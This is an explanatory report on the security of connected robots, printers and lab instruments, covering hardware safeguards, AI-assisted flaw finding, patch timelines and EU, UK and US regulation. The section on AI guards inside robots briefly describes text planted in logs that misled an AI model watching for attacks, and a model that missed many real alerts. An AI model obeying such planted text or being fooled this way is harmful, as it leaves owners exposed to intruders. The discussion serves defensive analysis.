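The drawbacks of independent protection vary a lot. A thermal fuse can cost less than a dollar, but someone has to replace it when it opens. For robots, the main drawback is usually that the machine can do less. An arm whose motors can push with at most 140 newtons, half the limit for a brief blow to the chest, can lift no more than about 14 kg, and less if it also has to support its own weight. That is enough for laundry but not for helping someone out of bed. Gearing that halves a robot's top speed cuts its maximum kinetic energy by three quarters, but doubles the time it takes to cross a room.

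A hard-wired stop barely limits what a machine can do, but someone has to be there to press it, and a balancing robot may fall on them when they do.

Independent protection also works only against dangers that its designers could define in advance as too much heat, speed or force. It won't detect a weak propeller or an altered test result, and a thermal fuse won't open when a freezer warms to room temperature, because that isn't hot enough.

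Buyers can see how much a robot lifts but not whether it has a fuse, so a maker that spends money on protection may lose customers to one that doesn't.

### Finding flaws with AI before release

AI is most useful to defenders before a product goes on sale, because a flaw the maker removes then never reaches anyone's home. By October 2025, AI agents had found, confirmed and repaired flaws in real software without human help, according to Lbath and colleagues.

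Anthropic has made the largest effort so far. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws in roughly the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Another flaw, in wolfSSL, a program that billions of devices use to secure their connections, would have let an attacker impersonate a trusted website. wolfSSL's developers have fixed it, but a device with an old copy in its firmware stays vulnerable until its manufacturer sends out an update.

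Nobody can change the first program in the boot chain after the factory has made the chip. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents built to look for flaws in the code and circuits behind secure boot. The agents first read each project's account of what it has to defend against, because this kind of code repeats checks on purpose and can look wrong to an outsider. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 security flaws that they had not known about.

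The agents also missed at least half of the 34 known flaws in a test, finding 10 with one model and 17 with a stronger one. With the first model, they noticed 18 but wrongly dismissed eight on review. The code came from chips for data centres and Chromebooks, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a robot maker that has never written down what its firmware should defend against.

AI finds it harder to judge firmware when it can't see the device running. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent that reported a flaw in a device's Bluetooth encryption because the keys in the firmware file were blank. A person prompted the agent to check, and the real device's behaviour showed that the report was wrong. A manufacturer has the device, the source code and the engineers who wrote it, so it should get better results than an attacker using the same AI model.

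### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Open-source projects have trouble fixing flaws as fast as AI finds them. By late May, maintainers had fixed 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic pointed out that most of the reports were recent, but acknowledged that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the figures "fishy" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) later compared Anthropic's public records and found that one listed 202 flaws as fixed and another 421, out of 26,153 findings. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about flaws, but anyone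 can check the comparison.

By November, maintainers had fixed a quarter of the flaws that a security firm had reviewed before Anthropic reported them, but only 5% of those that Anthropic sent without such a review. Lbath and colleagues also found that outside maintainers fix few of the reports that arrive in bulk, while several companies that scanned their own code released many times more fixes than before. A robot maker would therefore gain more from checking its own firmware than from waiting for outsiders to do it.

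The number of published CVEs rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. In a large sample of flaws, makers took a median of 96 to 119 days to release a fix in every year since 2016, including 2026. By Lbath and colleagues' measure, attacks have not sped up noticeably either.

Google's figures are more worrying. *Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers used 141 different flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Attackers began using one flaw, which an AI agent had discovered, within four days of its disclosure. The two accounts are compatible, because attackers can use more flaws without using each one sooner.

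Four days is very little time for owners. In one study cited by Lbath and colleagues, automatic updates took 27 days to reach half of the vulnerable computers, and manual ones took 41. If updates continue at a steady rate, the share still vulnerable after *t* days is

0.5^(*t*/27) with automatic updates, and 0.5^(*t*/41) with manual ones.

After four days, an attacker can still use 90% of machines with automatic updates and 93% of those without, so automatic updates make almost no difference to the first attacks. After 90 days, the figures are about 10% and 22%, so automatic updates have more than halved the number of machines that an attacker can still use. Robots may well be slower to update than the computers in the study, since many spend weeks switched off.

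For a product whose maker has gone out of business or ended support, the share stays at 100%. Signed updates make this worse, because nobody else can produce a fix that the machine will accept. Lee suggests protecting such equipment with a firewall that recognises and blocks known attacks. A laboratory can do this if it has staff to keep the firewall current. At home, taking the machine offline is more realistic, and many vacuums will still clean when someone presses the button on top.

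### AI guards inside robots

*Cybersecurity AI* proposes putting defensive AI agents inside robots. Each agent would learn how its robot normally behaves, notice unusual connections or commands, repair flaws by itself and warn other robots. Robots would then depend less on their makers for fixes, which would help when a maker ignores reports of flaws or no longer exists. The paper does not test such an agent. The proposal comes from Alias Robotics, which sells a defence called the Robot Immune System.

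The agent's ability to repair flaws is the riskiest part. If a device accepts only signed updates, an agent that writes its own repairs would need an exception to the signature check, which an intruder who took over or misled the agent could also use. The agent may not be hard to mislead. In one experiment that Lbath and colleagues cite, text planted in a computer's logs misled an AI model that was looking for attacks. In another, a model missed at least 40% of the alerts that came from real attacks.

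An agent that could only alert the owner and put the robot into a safe posture, without changing any firmware, would be easier to justify. Its worst mistake would be stopping a robot that was working properly, though an attacker could trigger such stops on purpose. Even this agent would need testing on real robots, with attackers trying to fool it, before buyers could rely on it.

### Where to start

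A household can do most of this in an afternoon:

- Before buying anything that heats, cuts or lifts, ask the maker which protection works without software and how long updates will continue.
- Turn on automatic updates and use a password that no other account has.
- Put connected machines on a guest network that keeps devices apart, and turn off any radio that nobody uses.
- Switch dangerous machines off at the wall when nobody is there. A smart plug is a poor substitute, because an attacker may be able to switch it back on.

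In a workshop, several people share machines that can start fires or cut:

- Fit heaters with thermal fuses, and check that the lid switch on a laser cutter cuts the laser's power directly.
- Keep the stop button within reach of the operator but outside the reach of the machine.
- Load jobs from a memory card or one dedicated computer, and require someone to start each job at the machine.

A laboratory has more to lose, and usually has IT staff to help:

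- List every instrument that can heat, spin or dispense, along with the few computers it needs to communicate with, and block the rest.
- Give freezers and incubators a separate temperature alarm that doesn't use their own software or network.
- Test updates on one instrument before installing them on the others, and put a firewall in front of those that no longer get any.
- Keep a second instrument on another network, or an agreement with another laboratory, for samples that can't wait.

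## What must manufacturers do by law?

From December 2027, manufacturers will have to protect most new connected products sold in the European Union against attackers. They already have to report flaws that attackers are using. The UK has banned shared default passwords on consumer devices since April 2024. The United States has no comparable national law, but in July 2026 it stopped approving new models of most foreign-made mobile robots. The strictest rules don't cover most machines that people already own.

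### What the EU requires, and when

| Law | Applies from | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Radio-equipment security rules | 1 August 2025 | Wireless devices must protect networks, personal data and payments |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | Makers must report flaws that attackers are using |
| Product Liability Directive | Products new to the market after 8 December 2026 | Makers must pay for harm caused by defects, including software defects |
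| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Tampering must not make a machine dangerous |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | 11 December 2027 | Products must be secure when sold, and makers must fix flaws |

The radio-equipment rules cover many wireless devices, including baby monitors, fitness trackers and connected industrial machinery, according to Digital Watch's *EU extends cybersecurity deadline for wireless devices*. None of the rules' three security aims concerns an intruder who makes a robot hit someone. CAICT's *The Commission issues (EU) 2026/339, replacing the Cybersecurity Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* reports that these rules will end on the day the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) begin.

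The CRA is much broader. It applies to products that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or network, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. It covers robot vacuums, humanoids, 3D printers and most laboratory instruments, though medical devices have their own rules. It also covers the maker's servers if the product needs them to work.

The main duties bar manufacturers from selling products with known flaws that an attacker could use. Each product must also have secure default settings, check who is giving it commands, and protect its firmware against unauthorised changes. The manufacturer must provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the makers of most products will assess their own compliance, so a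 careless manufacturer may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

### Reports within 24 hours

According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a manufacturer that learns someone is using a flaw in its lawnmowers to attack them must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

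The CRA sets no fixed deadline for the fix itself. If the maker needed 100 days, about the median that Lbath and colleagues found for software flaws, the final report would be due on day 114. From December 2027 the maker will have to deal with flaws "without delay", but that requirement is much harder to enforce than a date.

The reporting duty also applies to old products, including ones the maker no longer supports. But makers don't have to search their old products for problems, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, so a maker that never looks will have little to report.

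Makers also don't have to report a flaw that only researchers have used. They probably wouldn't have had to report the DJI, Shark and UniBLEed flaws, because nobody has shown that criminals used them. Anycubic probably would have had to report the flaw in its cloud server, because an intruder used it.

### Machines that could injure someone

The Machinery Regulation deals most directly with attacks that make a machine dangerous. Section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption, requires manufacturers to design a machine so that connecting another device to it does not create a hazard. Nemko's *EU Machinery Regulation* adds that manufacturers must secure control systems against tampering. Nemko sells certification, so it benefits if manufacturers take these duties seriously.

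Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" where the risks justify it, so a maker can't ignore an attack just because it would be a crime. After UniPwn and UniBLEed, a maker would struggle to argue that a Bluetooth attack on a humanoid was unforeseeable. It could more easily argue this about an attack in which an innocent-looking errand gets past a safety filter.

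The regulation covers industrial arms, mills and robot lawnmowers, and it specifically mentions 3D printers. It excludes household appliances that other EU safety laws cover, which probably includes most robot vacuums. This matters little for vacuums, which can do little damage. But a manufacturer might argue that a humanoid sold for folding laundry is also a household appliance. If that argument succeeded, the regulation would not apply to one of the strongest robots in the home, even though it is the law best suited to it.

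The EU amended the Machinery Regulation in 2026 but kept its start date. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a camera system that detects people could have come under both the machinery rules and the EU's AI Act. Under the amendment, makers will mainly follow the machinery rules, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. Baker McKenzie explains that machines that reach the market before 20 January 2027 only have to meet the previous directive, from 2006.

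### Who pays after an injury?

The EU's Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. Inside Privacy notes that the new version covers software and AI and lets victims claim for psychological harm. The new version applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*.

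EU countries have until 9 December to put the directive into national law. In June, only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), so some will probably be late.

A victim normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. But a court will presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Someone injured by a hijacked lawnmower could therefore use a breach of the Machinery Regulation as evidence against the mower's maker. The maker can't reduce the compensation by blaming the hacker who used the flaw. This gives makers a financial reason to prevent attacks, even if no regulator inspects their products.

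The directive does not cover damage to the defective product itself or to property that people use only for work. The owner of a printer that wrecked itself, or a laboratory that lost its samples, would have to seek compensation under other laws.

### The UK's three rules

The UK's product security regime, which took effect on 29 April 2024, requires each device's password to be unique or chosen by its owner. Manufacturers must publish a way to report flaws, and they must tell buyers how long they will provide security updates. They choose that period, so they may lawfully offer a very short one.

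The Office for Product Safety and Standards can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It does not appear to have announced any major fine under the rules, so it is hard to judge how much they have changed manufacturers' behaviour.

Northern Ireland also follows some EU product law. A paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms that the Machinery Regulation will apply there, and CMS's *Transposition Time* reports that the Product Liability Directive will too.

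### The American ban on new foreign robots

Most electronic devices need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can sell them in the United States. On 28 July 2026 the FCC added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, a list of equipment that national security agencies consider too risky. New models of these devices can't get approval unless the Department of War makes an exception. Shops can still sell models that already had approval, and owners can keep using their robots, according to the FCC (2026).

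The ban covers robots that move along the ground, sense their surroundings, have a network connection and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any dock. The FCC has confirmed that robot vacuums count, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds*. Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) adds that automated warehouse carts may count even if they follow fixed routes. The definition leaves out fixed industrial arms, 3D printers and instruments that stay on a bench.

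Whether a robot counts as foreign-made depends on where it is built and where its parts come from, not on how secure it is. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that a robot avoids the ban if its maker builds it in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. A US-built robot with $10,000 worth of parts, $7,000 of them American, would therefore pass in 2028 but fail in 2029, even if its software stayed the same.

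The agencies' evidence included a 2026 flaw that exposed camera feeds and floor plans from thousands of household robots, which matches the DJI case. But two American companies, SharkNinja and Ghost Robotics, have also sold robots that strangers could control. The agencies have a stronger argument when they warn that foreign governments could take control of robots through their makers. Unitree's undisclosed remote-access service on the Go1 shows that a maker can have this kind of access, but it doesn't show that China's government ever used it.

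The ban could make existing robots less safe. Under FCC rules, makers can't freely modify equipment on the Covered List, and Sidley notes that this would have blocked even minor security patches for robots already on sale. The FCC has waived the restriction until at least 1 January 2029 for software updates that protect consumers. The waiver doesn't cover hardware, so a maker might not be able to add a physical safeguard to an existing model.

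The immediate effect on sales is small. *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026) reports that Unitree's existing main products are still authorised. *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots*, from the product review site Vacuum Wars, reports that four lawnmowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna received the first exceptions in September.

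The ban also does not stop the federal government from buying foreign robots. A bill described by the Office of Senator Cotton would bar the government from buying or using ground robots from companies in countries such as China. In July the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would have the Pentagon consider a nationwide ban on Chinese robots, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026).

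A label could help buyers more directly, but the voluntary US Cyber Trust Mark has stalled. Neenan (2026) reports that the FCC paused the programme in June 2025 over the Chinese ties of UL Solutions, the testing company due to run it, and that UL Solutions withdrew that December. The FCC chose ioXt Alliance as the replacement in April 2026, but the FCC's announcement (2026) said the two still had to finalise the programme.

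### Security standards and safety standards

Technical standards are usually voluntary, but if a maker follows a "harmonised" standard in the EU, regulators presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Many of the standards for the CRA are unfinished. ERP Today's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the standards body ETSI has circulated 17 final drafts. The Commission has proposed giving standards writers two more months for the work due in 2026, but makers' deadlines have not changed.

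Security standards and robot safety standards deal with different dangers. ETSI EN 303 645, the main security standard for consumer devices, covers attacks, mostly simple ones such as trying default passwords. It doesn't limit how hard a robot may push. The UK took its three rules from this standard.

Safety standards mostly deal with faults, accidents and foreseeable misuse. ISO 10218, which contains the contact limits for industrial arms, added cybersecurity requirements in 2025 for attacks that could affect safety. ISO 13482, the 2014 standard for personal care robots, covers accidents but not attacks. Engineers are still writing ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance, such as humanoids. It won't set requirements for humanoids in homes.

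A robot that meets only safety standards or only cybersecurity standards can still be dangerous. An intruder may be able to switch off safeguards designed only for accidents, and good passwords don't reduce the force of a powerful arm when its software malfunctions.

### Which of the known flaws would be illegal?

The table applies the UK regime and the CRA to weaknesses that researchers have found, except in the last row, where the Machinery Regulation matters more. No court has ruled on any of these cases.

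| Weakness | UK product security rules | New EU products from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Every device has the same default password | Illegal | Almost certainly illegal |
| Every robot has the same encryption key (UniPwn) | Not covered | Probably illegal |
| A server lets customers command other people's robots (DJI, Shark) | Not covered | Probably illegal |
| A robot accepts firmware without checking a signature (HOBOT) | Not covered | Probably illegal |
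| The maker refuses reports from researchers (Hypershell) | Probably illegal | Illegal |
| Only the firmware limits a heater's temperature | Not covered | Depends on the maker's risk assessment |

The UK's password rule does not cover encryption keys, so it would not have applied to one of the most serious robot flaws. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) has broader requirements, which would probably have made most of these products unlawful.

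The most worrying gap concerns heaters. The Machinery Regulation requires a 3D printer to be safe but does not specify a thermal fuse, which would work independently of the software. A manufacturer could argue that signed updates protect the temperature limit well enough, though they did not protect the Prusa printer. Regulators could close this gap by requiring protection outside the software on any machine that could start a fire or seriously injure someone.

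Devices sold before the CRA's main duties begin are a much larger gap. These duties apply to each unit, not each model, so a Unitree G1 that first reaches the EU market in 2028 must comply, but an identical one that arrived in 2026 doesn't have to unless someone substantially modifies it. If sales are steady and owners keep their printers for eight years (invented assumptions), half of the printers in use in December 2031 will predate the duties.

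Laws also have little effect on sellers who intend to break them. Videostrong built malware into its TV boxes, which was already illegal in most countries.

### Objections to the cost

*Digital simplification package* (2025), by the European technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, argues that early warnings push companies to submit speculative or incomplete information, and calls for a single 72-hour deadline instead. The objection is reasonable for complicated attacks, but the CRA's early warning requires very little information, and the details can wait for the full notification. During the two extra days the proposal would allow, an attacker with access to a maker's servers could reach every connected robot the company has sold.

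Smaller manufacturers have a stronger complaint, because much of the cost is the same however many machines they sell. If testing and paperwork for one model cost €200,000 (an invented figure), a company that sells 100,000 vacuums pays €2 for each, while one that sells 500 laboratory instruments pays €400 for each. The German press release *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) verschlanken / Mittelständische Unternehmen entlasten* (2026) called in November for a slimmer law and relief for mid-sized companies.

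The European Commission has responded mainly with guidance. *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* presents this guidance, which is for businesses of all sizes, as simplification. When it proposed the law in 2022, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €29 billion and that companies would save €180 billion to €290 billion a year from fewer security incidents. The Commission was defending its own proposal, and most of the savings would come from preventing ordinary intrusions rather than injuries.

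For a small maker of robots or printers, five years of updates may be the most expensive duty, because the company has to keep paying engineers to work on a product it no longer sells. Relief for small companies would do less harm if it reduced their paperwork but still required the updates.
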